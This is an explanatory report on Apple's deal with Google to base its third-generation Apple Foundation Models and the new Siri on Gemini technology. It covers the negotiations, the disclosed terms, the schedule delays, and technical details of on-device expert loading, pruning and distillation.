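But in June, Gurman reported that Federighi, Rockwell and other executives already considered Apple's models inferior and saw no need to rely on them when a partner could supply better ones. Test scores Apple published the following month also showed its server model trailing GPT-4o. The executives still thought Apple should eventually own its models, if they improved.

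The search for a supplier may have made that harder. According to Gurman, some members of the foundation models team felt the search made them look responsible for Apple's troubles with AI, and said they could leave. In a later account summarized by The Decoder, Rockwell called a press article, apparently Gurman's, "bullshit", but nobody seemed convinced. By early September, about ten people had left the team since its head, Ruoming Pang, went to Meta. Pay alone could explain many of these departures. Meta was reportedly offering some engineers $10 million to $40 million a year or more, while Apple often paid half the market rate or less.

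Apple kept working on its own large models. In November, Bloomberg reported that Apple was developing one with 1 trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready as early as 2026. Apple meant to use Google's model only until its own were powerful enough, according to MacTrast's *Apple’s Upcoming More Capable Siri to Be Powered By Google’s Gemini*.

### Google's offer

Rockwell's group had tested Gemini from the start, but Google wasn't the early favorite. Bloomberg's sources said Apple turned to Google because of Anthropic's price. On August 22, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had recently asked Google about building a custom model, and that Google had begun training one that could run on Apple's servers. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the two companies were fine-tuning and testing the model together.

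They hadn't yet settled how much of Siri it would run. Apple was building the assistant around three components: a planner, which interprets a request and decides how to respond; a search system, which looks through the web or the user's data; and a summarizer, which turns the results into an answer. In Apple's airport demonstration, for example, the planner would decide to look for the mother's flight in the user's email and then check its status. The search system would find the email, and the summarizer would write the reply.

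In September Apple was leaning toward Gemini for the summarizer but was still considering Gemini, Claude and its own models for the planner. It planned to use its own models to search personal data. By November it had chosen Gemini for both the summarizer and the planner, according to the Bloomberg report quoted by Gruber (2025).

Bloomberg said that last choice would help protect privacy because outside technology wouldn't process customers' information. This is only partly convincing, because a summarizer has to read at least the relevant part of the mother's email to write a reply based on it. Unless Apple used a different summarizer for personal data, Gemini would process some of it. The main protection would have been that Gemini ran on Apple's servers, where Google couldn't access the data.

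On November 5, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, and that the companies were finalizing the agreement. Both figures came from unnamed people, and the companies confirmed neither when they announced the deal in January. That month, a person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times that Apple could pay Google several billion dollars over time, which is roughly consistent with $1 billion a year over a contract of several years.

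Google's model would have 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times the reported 150 billion in Apple's cloud model, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Siri Will Be Powered By Google Gemini* (2025). It would not necessarily need eight times as much computation per answer, because Apple's server model was sparse and Google's probably was too.

### Why Google won

Apple and Google said in a joint statement that Apple had determined, after "careful evaluation", that Google's technology was the "most capable foundation" for Apple's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Gurman's November report that Apple's comparison had found Anthropic's model better, but that Google made more sense financially, partly because of the companies' existing search relationship.

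Gemini may have improved after Apple's first comparisons in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, so Apple could have sincerely believed the following January that Google was ahead. But the companies were already finalizing their agreement before that release. If Apple chose Google because of the new model, it must have seen the model early, and none of the reports mentions that.

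The statement also refers to Google's "AI technology" as a foundation for Apple's own models, which is broader than a claim that Gemini beat Claude in a test of Siri requests. A supplier's willingness to customize its model, for instance, could count toward a good foundation. Apple also had a reason to talk about quality in public, since few companies would announce that they had picked the second-best product because it was cheaper.

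Price is the best-supported explanation for why Google beat Anthropic. Bloomberg has cited it since June 2025. The reported gap would be at least $18 billion over four years if Anthropic's annual fee started at $1.5 billion or more and doubled three times while Google's stayed flat.

Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, argued that Apple gave up little by taking the cheaper offer. In his experience, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were close to one another, while Siri was at least two generations behind all of them. On this view, Apple went outside to get a better model, then chose among the good ones on price. This is a sensible reading, though it relies on Gruber's everyday use of the chatbots rather than a test of Siri's tasks. Small differences can also matter when an assistant has to complete several steps. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 97% would raise the success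 rate of a five-step request from 77% to about 86%. But even an advantage of that size might not have been worth $18 billion to Apple, especially if it saw the deal as temporary.

The search relationship probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Google was already paying Apple about $20 billion a year, so the reported price of the model would reduce that income by about 5%, as Gruber noted. The antitrust case had put those payments in doubt until the September ruling. The ruling removed a large uncertainty in the same week that the companies agreed on formal tests, but it can't have started the project, because Google was training a model for Apple by August.

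There is less evidence that Google won because of its computing capacity. Google has far more of its own data centers and AI chips than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Apple had already trained its server model on Google's chips. But in all the 2025 reports, Gemini was to answer Siri's requests on Apple's servers, which would have made Google's data centers less important. That arrangement may also have lowered the price, since Google's costs would be much smaller if it didn't run the model itself, as Siegler observed in August. By January the agreement also covered Google's cloud technology, so capacity may have mattered more by the end of the negotiations than at the start.

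## The January 2026 agreement and its known terms

The joint statement announcing the agreement is four sentences and 96 words long. Apple gave part of it to Jim Cramer of CNBC, and Google posted the full text on X and on its blog. Both of Google's copies have a lowercase L in place of the "I" in "AI", which may mean that someone copied the text from an image, as Gruber suggested in Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*. Apple declined to comment on the terms, and Google referred CNBC back to the statement. The contract is secret, so the statement's exact wording matters.

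### The statement, clause by clause

The companies call the agreement a "multi-year collaboration" but gave no end date. They promised to base "the next generation" of Apple Foundation Models on Google's technology. Apple introduced its first two generations a year apart, so a multi-year agreement could easily cover more than one new generation, but the companies committed only to the next one.

"Based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" could mean that Apple runs Gemini almost unchanged under an Apple name, adjusts it with further training, or uses its outputs to train new models. "Cloud technology" could refer to chips for training the models, servers for answering users' requests, or both.

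Apple also needed a model far smaller than the one Bloomberg had reported, which had 1.2 trillion parameters, too many for any phone to hold. The companies said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices, and both earlier generations of Apple's models had included one small enough for a phone.

Gruber mocked the claim that Google's technology is the best "foundation" for Apple Foundation Models. He wrote that a foundation doesn't have a foundation, so the wording showed that Apple's models never had one. That's a little unfair to Apple, whose small model had done well for its size. Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, called the same phrase a painful acknowledgement about Apple's own AI. That description is more accurate, given how far Apple's server model trailed its rivals.

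The new models will "help power" future features, wording that leaves room for Apple's own software, and perhaps other models, to do part of the work. On the first day, AppleInsider (2026) objected to reports that Apple was giving up its own Siri in favor of Gemini. The objection was fair, because the companies had described Google's technology as part of an Apple product. But they didn't say how large a part, and "help power" would still be accurate if models based on Gemini did nearly all of Siri's language work.

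The only deadline in the companies' statement is "this year", which gave Apple until December 31, 2026. Apple was aiming for the spring but didn't say so in the statement, so it broke no public promise when the date slipped. The companies also didn't define "a more personalized Siri". Most people took it to mean the features Apple had shown in June 2024, but Apple could have released only some of them and still kept its promise.

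On privacy, the companies said Apple Intelligence "will continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". This didn't rule out sending requests to a Google data center. Private Cloud Compute is a system for processing requests, and the companies didn't promise to keep all of its machines in Apple's buildings or to use only Apple's chips. Many readers would have assumed otherwise, because it had so far run on Apple's own servers. The companies also said Apple would maintain its "industry-leading privacy standards", which is too vague to check. AppleInsider compared the arrangement to the ChatGPT option in Siri, where OpenAI can't train on users' data, but the comparison is misleading because questions for ChatGPT go to OpenAI, outside Private Cloud Compute.

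### First reactions

Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $4 trillion in market value for the first time that day. Its shares rose as much as 1.7%, to a record $334.04, according to the Reuters story in Pakistan Today's *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). They closed at $331.86, according to Wealth Professional's *Mag 7 member’s AI win pushes it into US$4 trillion club*, which works out to a gain of about 1%. Apple's shares were up 0.7% during the day, Osipov reported, and the company was worth about $3.8 trillion. Alphabet had overtaken Apple the week before, for the first time since 2019.

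The share prices are weak evidence of what the deal is worth to either company. Alphabet's 1% gain added about $40 billion to its value, far more than anyone expects Apple to pay, but shares often move by that much for no clear reason. Investors had also had two months to react to the main terms, which Bloomberg had already reported.

Analysts mostly treated the deal as a win for Google. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called it a "major validation moment for Google" (Liedtke, 2026, *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’*). Nusca thought it also gave Apple time to fix its own AI. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, objected that the deal gave Google too much power.

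### What the executives added

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, took questions about the deal on January 29, during the company's quarterly call with financial analysts. *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026) provides a transcript. Cook mostly repeated the statement, but he added that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff", while the personalized Siri would be a collaboration with Google. He didn't say what Apple's continuing work on its own AI was for.

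Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Apple would get a share of revenue from the partnership, as it does in search. Cook replied that Apple was "not releasing the details". Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan asked whether the deal changed Apple's plans for Private Cloud Compute. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, wouldn't discuss the arrangement either, but said Apple uses both its own data centers and other companies'. Another analyst asked whether Apple had reserved enough capacity for the new Siri. Cook said demand was hard to estimate, but that Apple either had the capacity or was adding it.

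On Alphabet's February 4 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google was working with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider" and to develop the next generation of Apple's models (*2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, repeated this almost word for word, so the wording was probably agreed in advance. The phrase "preferred Cloud provider" isn't in the joint statement. It suggests that Apple will buy more from Google than access to a model, but it doesn't commit Apple to a particular amount, and "preferred" implies that Apple can use other providers too.

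Near the end of that call, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked how Google would structure partnerships like the one with Apple. He pointed out that Google's older deals shared search revenue, but that Gemini might be useful to a partner's customers without producing many searches. In response, Schindler talked at length about how well search advertising was doing and didn't mention Apple.

### Terms known only from press reports

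The best-known figure is a price of about $1 billion a year, which Bloomberg reported in *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025). The companies were still finalizing the agreement, so the final price may be different.

A Financial Times source described a cloud computing contract that "could lead to" Apple paying Google several billion dollars in all, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features*. The article *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* contrasts this with a license. A license typically gives the customer the right to use a model for a set fee, while a cloud customer pays for computing services, often with a minimum commitment, and the bill can grow with use. The phrase "could lead to" suggests that the total isn't fixed, in which case the $1 billion may be a minimum or a forecast.

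Apple is paying for the model through a cloud contract, although the model was supposed to run on Apple's own servers. The contract may also cover the computing power needed to customize and train models, and Apple may have planned to use Google's servers later. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that Apple would start with a version of Gemini modified for its own servers, known internally as Apple Foundation Models Version 10. A more capable Version 11 would follow later in 2026 and might run on Google's servers.

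Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management estimated that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). That would equal five years at $1 billion a year, but an analyst's estimate isn't evidence that the contract lasts five years.

In March 2026 The Information reported that the deal was "deeper than previously known". Earlier reports said that Apple was fine-tuning a version of Gemini to answer the way Apple wanted. A person with direct knowledge of the arrangement told The Information that Apple had complete access to the Gemini model in its own data centers and could use it to produce smaller models through distillation, including ones that fit on a phone.

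This would be a valuable right. AI companies' standard terms usually forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one. Ordinary customers also tend to see mainly the finished text, while a company running the model on its own machines can record its token probabilities, which are better for distillation. Gemini would also be a far stronger teacher than the one Apple built for its previous on-device model.

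Distillation seems like the strongest evidence that the deal goes deeper than "white-labelling" (putting one's own brand on another company's product), because a company that can distill a model can make new ones. Gruber thought the biggest sign was Apple's right to run the models in its own data centers, but a company can host a white-labelled product on its own servers without being allowed to change it. The Information's report relies on a single unnamed person, but it fits the joint statement, which required models small enough for Apple's devices.

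Bloomberg also reported in November that Apple would treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier. Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year* wrongly concluded that iPhone users would never know Google was involved; both companies announced the partnership, and Cook discussed it with investors. Apple could still leave Google's name out of Siri, and the statement doesn't mention branding.

Bloomberg reported that Apple saw Gemini only as a stopgap, according to Babu's summary for Reuters. That is compatible with a multiyear contract, because Apple could develop its own models while paying for Google's.

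### The price per device

In January Apple (2026) counted more than 2.5 billion active devices. If it pays Google $1 billion a year, that comes to about 40 cents per device:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,500,000,000 = $0.40

That's a little over 3 cents a month per device. It understates the cost per user of the new Siri, because the count includes many devices too old to run Apple Intelligence. Parekh declined to tell analysts what share can run it. If, hypothetically, a quarter could, the price would be $1.60 a year per capable device.

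Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for search, roughly 20 times the reported $1 billion annual price of the model. The search payments come to $8 a year for each of the same 2.5 billion devices, and Munster's $5 billion would equal three months of them. Apple could also afford the model without Google's money. It took in $143.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so $1 billion is about 15 hours of revenue.

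These comparisons show that the reported price is small for Apple, but they don't show that the model is worth only a twentieth as much as the search deal. Google pays for search because it earns advertising revenue from iPhone users, while Apple is buying technology it could have bought elsewhere or tried to build. The $20 billion figure is for 2022, and Liedtke puts the current payments higher. Nobody has reported that the companies subtract one payment from the other.

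### What the companies haven't disclosed

Apple and Google haven't said how long the contract lasts, whether it is exclusive, how either company can end it, or who owns the resulting models.

Exclusivity could apply to either company. Google clearly hasn't promised to keep Gemini from other phone makers, since Samsung already uses it and, according to Reuters, planned to double the number of its mobile devices with Gemini-powered features in 2026. Google may have promised not to sell Apple's customized version to anyone else. Apple already offered ChatGPT in Siri when it signed, but it's unclear whether it could base some of its own foundation models on another company's model, such as Claude, while the contract lasts.

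The exit terms matter most if Gemini is a stopgap. If Apple stopped paying Google in 2029, it would presumably lose access to new versions of Gemini and might have to delete the copy on its servers. By then, many iPhones might contain a small model trained using Gemini. If the contract lets Apple keep that model and train successors from it, leaving would be fairly easy. If Apple's rights to the model end with the contract, Apple would have to replace it on all those phones, and Google could ask for a much higher price to renew.

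Apple's name on the models doesn't show who owns them, because companies often put their own brand on products that contain licensed technology. Apple might own the changes it made but not the underlying Gemini model, and the two companies could have agreed on different rules for distilled models. Cook's description of the work as a collaboration fits any of these arrangements.

The deal may also include revenue sharing, though neither company has confirmed this. Reitzes asked about Apple receiving a share, while Fortune (2026) suggested that Google might receive one from products that people discover and buy through the Gemini-based Siri. If the companies do share revenue, $1 billion a year could be a poor measure of the deal's value. The search payments stayed secret until the government's antitrust case revealed them, so the details of this contract may also stay secret unless it ends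 up in court.

### The slip from iOS 26.4 to iOS 27

When the companies announced the deal, the press expected the first results within a few months. Apple planned to put some of the new Siri features in iOS 26.4, its spring update, and the rest of the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27 that autumn. (Apple began numbering its systems by year in 2025 and went straight from iOS 18 to iOS 26, so iOS 27 is only two major versions after the one it first promised the features for.)

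In February 2026, reports emerged that the spring features had problems. MacRumors' *Google Confirms Gemini-Powered Siri Coming Later This Year* (2026) describes rumors that the problem was accuracy. Apple told CNBC that month that the new Siri was still due in 2026, and Apple released iOS 26.4 without it.

It is unclear from public reports whether the errors came from Gemini or from the software around it, such as the code that searches a user's messages. Apple had been testing and fine-tuning a Google model since September 2025, so having a strong model evidently wasn't enough to make the assistant reliable by spring. The features also rely on search, so a better model won't help much if the search software retrieves the wrong email.

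MacRumors argued that the update wasn't exactly delayed, since Apple had never publicly promised anything more specific than 2026. This is true of the promises Apple made after June 2025, but it's generous to Apple. Although the new Siri met the schedule in the January statement, it was about 15 months later than Apple originally planned for iOS 18.

Google gave the next public update on April 22, when Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, discussed the deal in the opening keynote of Google Cloud Next, the company's conference in Las Vegas. He called it "a monumental partnership" and described Google as Apple's "preferred cloud provider". He said that the two companies were developing Apple's next models "based on Gemini technology" and that these models would be used in future Apple Intelligence features, "including a more personalized Siri coming later this year".

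The published transcriptions differ by one word. Hall (2026), in *Google teases Gemini-powered Siri upgrade during Cloud Next keynote*, quotes Kurian as saying that the models "will help power" those features, while MacRumors and the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) have "now" instead of "help". Without "help", Kurian would be claiming a larger role for the models than the companies did in January. He probably didn't mean to, because the rest of the passage closely follows the joint statement and Pichai's remarks in February, and "now power future features" is an awkward thing to write in a script. He may have misspoken, or some of the transcribers may have misheard him.

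Some coverage read too much into Kurian's remarks. heise online's *Google Cloud* (2026) took him to mean that Google Cloud would operate the personalized Siri with its Gemini models, but he had said only that Google was helping to develop the models. As MacRumors noted, it was still unclear in April whether the new Siri would run on Private Cloud Compute or on Google's servers, though Apple had reportedly asked Google to look into setting up servers for Siri in Google's data centers. RedMonk called the remarks "a big deal" and pointed out that the news hadn't come from Apple, but almost all of it had been public since January in a statement Apple had approved.

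"Later this year" gave no date either, but it suggested iOS 27 because iOS 26.4 was already out. Hall expected Apple to show the first results of the partnership at its developer conference on June 8 and release them in September. When the conference began, almost five months after the announcement, neither company had publicly explained how Apple was turning Gemini into its own models.

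## The five models Apple built with Google

Apple introduced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3, on June 8, 2026, the first day of WWDC. AFM 3 includes five models, two that run on the user's device and three that run on servers. In a post on its machine learning research site, Apple called all of them "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Inputs | Main job |
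|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion, dense | Devices that support Apple Intelligence | Text, images | General tasks on the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, sparse (1 to 4 billion active) | Recent high-end iPhones, some iPads and Macs | Text, images, speech | Siri's new voices, dictation, text tasks |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Undisclosed, sparse | Servers with Apple chips | Text, images | Everyday server requests |
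| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Undisclosed | Servers with Apple chips | Text, images | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Undisclosed | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Text, images | Complex reasoning, multi-step use of tools |

AFM 3 Core is about as large as the 2025 on-device model, so Apple must have improved it mainly through better training. AFM 3 Cloud keeps the parallel-track design of the 2025 server model, with changes that make training more stable and help the model recall details from its input. The image model makes pictures and custom emoji, and edits photos. Apple added small adapters to it for particular tools, such as Spatial Reframing in Photos.

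AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most capable of the five and the only one that Apple didn't design for its own chips. It handles what Apple calls "agentic tool use", in which a model works through a task by issuing a series of commands to other software. It runs on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) in Google Cloud, inside an extension of Private Cloud Compute.

AFM 3 Core Advanced needs one of Apple's more powerful chips. Krause writes in *Apple Foundation Modelle* that the minimum phone is an iPhone 17 Pro, but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also lists the iPhone Air. Other devices that support Apple Intelligence use the smaller Core model.

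### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

On-device models for the general public mostly have just a few billion parameters, as 9to5Mac pointed out. Core Advanced has 20 billion, but the phone never loads all of them into working memory at once. According to Apple, it works like this:

1. The device keeps the full model in flash storage, the large but fairly slow storage that also holds photos and apps.
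2. When a request arrives, a small, dense part of the model processes the prompt and selects the experts that suit it.
3. The device copies those "routed experts" from flash into working memory.
4. There they join the "shared experts", which are active for every request. Together they form an ordinary dense model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
5. This smaller model produces the answer. Every so often, the selecting part chooses again, and the device swaps in any new experts it needs.

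Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of use. Siri's new voices and dictation use 1 billion, and harder tasks can use up to 4 billion.

The memory savings depend on how many bits the device uses to store each parameter. Apple says it compressed the AFM 3 models "substantially" but doesn't give a figure. Its 2025 on-device model used 2 bits for most parameters, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* explains. Assuming that Core Advanced does the same:

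- Full model in flash: 20 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 5 GB
- Active part at its smallest: 1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 0.25 GB
- Active part at its largest: 4 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 1 GB

The phones that run Core Advanced have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. The whole model would fit, but it would take up more than 40% of the memory that the operating system and every open app share. Loading only the active part takes up 2% to 8% of it.

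The assumption of 2 bits per parameter looks right. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) used macOS's built-in monitoring tools to watch Core Advanced run on a MacBook Pro. Simon didn't open the model's files, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. The Mac kept the experts in a 4.95 GB file. If that file holds all 20 billion parameters, as Simon believes, each takes up 1.98 bits.

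Just after a long request, Apple's software held 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Two small safety models that screen requests used 0.7 GiB, and Core Advanced and its supporting parts, such as the image processor, used the other 1.3 GiB. An open model of the same class held about 15 GiB when Simon ran it in the usual way.

Flash also prevents Core Advanced from selecting new experts for every token, the way a standard mixture of experts does. Apple says flash is too slow for the device to fetch them that often.

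Suppose Siri is speaking with 1 billion active parameters, half of them in routed experts. At 2 bits each, that half takes up 0.125 GB. If flash storage can deliver 2 GB a second (an illustrative figure), replacing those experts takes about 0.06 seconds. A device that did this for every token could produce at most 16 tokens a second, even if computing took no time. In the research version of Apple's speech system, a second of audio takes about 25 tokens, so Siri would keep stopping mid-sentence.

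Simon found that Core Advanced picks experts only about once every 32 tokens. Under the same assumptions, loading then adds about 0.002 seconds per token, which a listener wouldn't notice. A large share of the experts are always active, which also reduces loading because the device never has to reload them.

### The pruning method behind Core Advanced

Core Advanced uses Instruction-Following Pruning, which Apple's researchers published in January 2025, a year before the agreement with Google. Pruning means removing the less useful parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Engineers normally do this once, so if the model loses some of its math ability, for example, it loses it for every user. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen et al., 2025) describes a method that instead prunes the model differently for each prompt.

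They pruned the model's feed-forward blocks, which contain a large share of a language model's parameters. Such a block computes

F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

where X is the data entering the block, W₁ and W₂ are large tables of parameters, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The intermediate result, σ(XW₁), has thousands of entries for each token. The method multiplies those entries by a mask, m, made up of ones and zeros:

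F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry contributes nothing to the result where the mask is zero, so the computer can skip the matching column of W₁ and row of W₂.

A separate model with 302 million parameters produces the mask. It processes the prompt and scores every entry, and the software keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The researchers trained this small model together with the main one so that the main one would learn to work with most of its parts missing. In the first stage of training, they split each text into chunks and used one chunk to choose the parameters for predicting the next. Core Advanced does something similar when it reselects its experts partway through an answer.

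In their main experiments, the researchers pruned models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters down to 3 billion active parameters. The table compares the pruned 9-billion-parameter model with ordinary dense models of 3 and 9 billion. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Dense, 3 billion | Pruned from 9 to 3 billion | Dense, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
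| Competition math (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The pruned model closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the small and large models on coding. It gained even more on planning tool use, which matters most for an assistant like Siri. On open-ended instructions, though, it closed only about a third of the gap.

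The selections were also similar for related subjects. Prompts about computer science activated many of the same parameters as coding prompts, and the parameters for math and physics prompts overlapped heavily. This helps explain why an assistant can keep one set of experts for many tokens, since a reply usually stays on one kind of task.

The model was almost as fast as the small dense one. Choosing and loading the parameters took 0.11 seconds, and the first token arrived after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the dense 3-billion-parameter model and 0.85 for the dense 9-billion-parameter one. But Hou and colleagues ran these tests on GPUs, so we can't tell from their loading time how long a phone takes to fetch experts from flash.

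Apple has also pushed the method much further than the published experiments. The paper's most extreme case used a quarter of the model's parameters, while Core Advanced uses between a fifth and a twentieth. Starting from a larger model didn't always help in the experiments. A 12-billion-parameter model pruned to 3 billion scored only 37.5 on planning tool use, well below the one pruned from 9 billion. Apple may have solved such problems since, but it hasn't published results showing that it has.

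The method suits a phone better than a server. A phone handles one person's requests at a time, so it needs only one selection of experts. A server saves money by processing many people's requests together, and each request might need a different selection. Hou and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, which may be why AFM 3 Cloud still uses a mixture of experts.

### How speech comes out of a language model

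Apple calls Core Advanced "natively multimodal". To speak in Siri's new voices, for example, the model produces tokens that stand for sounds, much as it produces tokens that stand for pieces of words. It doesn't write out a sentence for a separate speech program to read.

A second, much smaller model then turns those tokens into audio. *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds and produces 160 milliseconds of sound, so this part runs about 16 times faster than speech. The model uses a fixed stretch of recent sound instead of everything so far, so its working memory stays at about 21 MB however long an article Siri reads out.

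### How Apple trained the models

Apple pre-trained the AFM 3 models on the latest generation of cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Apple had already trained its 2025 server model on Google's chips, so using them wasn't a consequence of the Gemini agreement. But Apple says it "significantly scaled" pre-training this time.

Apple says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them for different hardware and jobs. It then applied fine-tuning, several stages of reinforcement learning, and the same kind of compression it used in 2025.

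The training data included public material, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by software. Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions with its products.

Apple's research post leaves out Gemini's part in the training, but Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, described it to reporters after the WWDC keynote. He presented every model except Cloud Pro and said Apple had trained these four on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

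That is distillation, with Gemini as the teacher. It confirmed much of what The Information had reported in March. Subramanya apparently didn't specify whether "outputs" meant only finished answers, which Apple could have listed as synthetic data, or also included Gemini's probabilities for each token. He also didn't say how much of the training relied on these outputs. His description would fit anything from a few thousand examples used to refine the style of the answers to trillions of tokens.

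### Whether these are Gemini models

The companies' wording became vaguer between January and June. In the January statement, they said Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In its June research post, Apple mentioned the collaboration with Google but not Gemini. Apple wrote in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, on its security site, that it had worked with Google to "leverage the technologies behind its Gemini family of models". Those technologies could include Google's training methods and software without including Gemini itself.

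At the same press talk, Craig Federighi said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). He added that Siri contains no code from the Gemini app, and that Apple doesn't rely on Google Search for its knowledge of the world.

The press struggled to summarize this. On June 8, MacRumors ran the headline *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). A day later, the site reported in another headline that the models contained "none" of Google's Gemini assistant. Federighi had said "none" about the Google Assistant, an older product, and his longer answer ruled out only the models that Google offers its customers. Both statements could be true even if Apple were running a version of Gemini that Google had built just for Apple.

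*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also wrongly quotes Subramanya as saying that the models were "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Those are the MacRumors reporter's words, explaining what Subramanya's remark implied. The same summary describes the whole family as distilled from Gemini, although MacRumors reported that the remark was about four models.

Whether a distilled model counts as "Gemini" depends partly on the definition. Core, Core Advanced and Cloud are Apple's models in the sense that a student model has its own design and parameters and can run without any of its teacher's code. Apple's researchers had published the methods behind Core Advanced and Cloud before the agreement. Apple also treats Gemini as a separate product in its *Foundation Models framework*, a toolkit for app developers, which offers Gemini and Claude as outside models that an app can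 use.

But Google could have played a large part in giving the models their abilities. As one piece of evidence, Simon found that Core Advanced splits text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Gemma 3 uses the tokenizer from Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

Distillation is easier when the teacher and student share a vocabulary, because they then divide text into the same tokens and the developer can compare their probabilities token by token. Developers usually choose a vocabulary before pre-training, because the model learns from text already divided into those tokens. So Google's technology probably entered the process at the beginning, earlier than Subramanya's word "refined" suggests.

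The vocabulary alone doesn't prove that Apple had an agreement with Google or that its models share parameters with Gemma. Gemma is openly available, and a model can use its tokenizer without sharing any of its parameters.

The most important unknown is what Apple meant by a "common initial foundation". It may have meant that all the models began with the same data and training methods, or that they began with a shared set of trained parameters. Engineers can expand or rearrange such parameters to make different designs, as Apple did in 2025 to make its teacher model. If Apple produced the parameters itself, Google supplied the chips and a teacher. If they came from a Gemini model, the whole family is literally "based on Gemini". Apple's statement that it scaled up pre-training makes it more likely that Apple produced them, but neither company has said where they came from.

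Based on the public evidence, the four models that Subramanya discussed are most fairly described as Apple models trained in part using Gemini. This description also seems compatible with the January statement, if "based on" can include training on a model's outputs.

### What is known about Cloud Pro

Subramanya's remark doesn't show how Apple made Cloud Pro. He was describing models "custom built for Apple Silicon", and Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia's chips, so he would have had to leave it out even if Apple had trained it the same way.

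Federighi did say that Cloud Pro's quality is "similar to Gemini frontier models". One obvious way to achieve that would be to start from a Gemini frontier model. Bloomberg had reported in January that Apple planned a more capable model for later in the year that might run on Google's servers, where Cloud Pro runs. A customized Gemini would not contradict Federighi, because Google wouldn't be offering it to anyone else.

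There is also some evidence that Cloud Pro isn't a modified Gemini. Apple includes it among the five "custom-built" models, and its claim about the common foundation covers "all models", which would rule out a modified Gemini if Apple trained that foundation from scratch. A student model can also perform almost as well as its teacher, especially if it is large, and a model in a data center doesn't have to fit on a phone.

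In an early version of its post, MacStories guessed that Cloud Pro was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Cloud on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the image model on Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. MacStories later removed this guess and wrote that the cloud models aren't Gemini models, which goes beyond what Apple has said about Cloud Pro.

Apple hasn't published Cloud Pro's size either. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that a model with 1.2 trillion parameters would run on Apple's own servers. That model may have become Cloud Pro, AFM 3 Cloud, or neither.

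### Apple's evaluations

Apple published results from its own human graders along with the models. In the main test, a grader compared two answers to the same prompt, one from the new model and one from its 2025 predecessor, and chose the better one or neither. Apple lists following instructions, truthfulness and presentation among the qualities its graders assess.

The first two columns of figures below are Apple's, in percent. The third is 100 minus their sum. The last is the new model's share of the cases in which graders chose a model.

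| Comparison with the previous generation | Preferred new | Preferred old | No preference | New model's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
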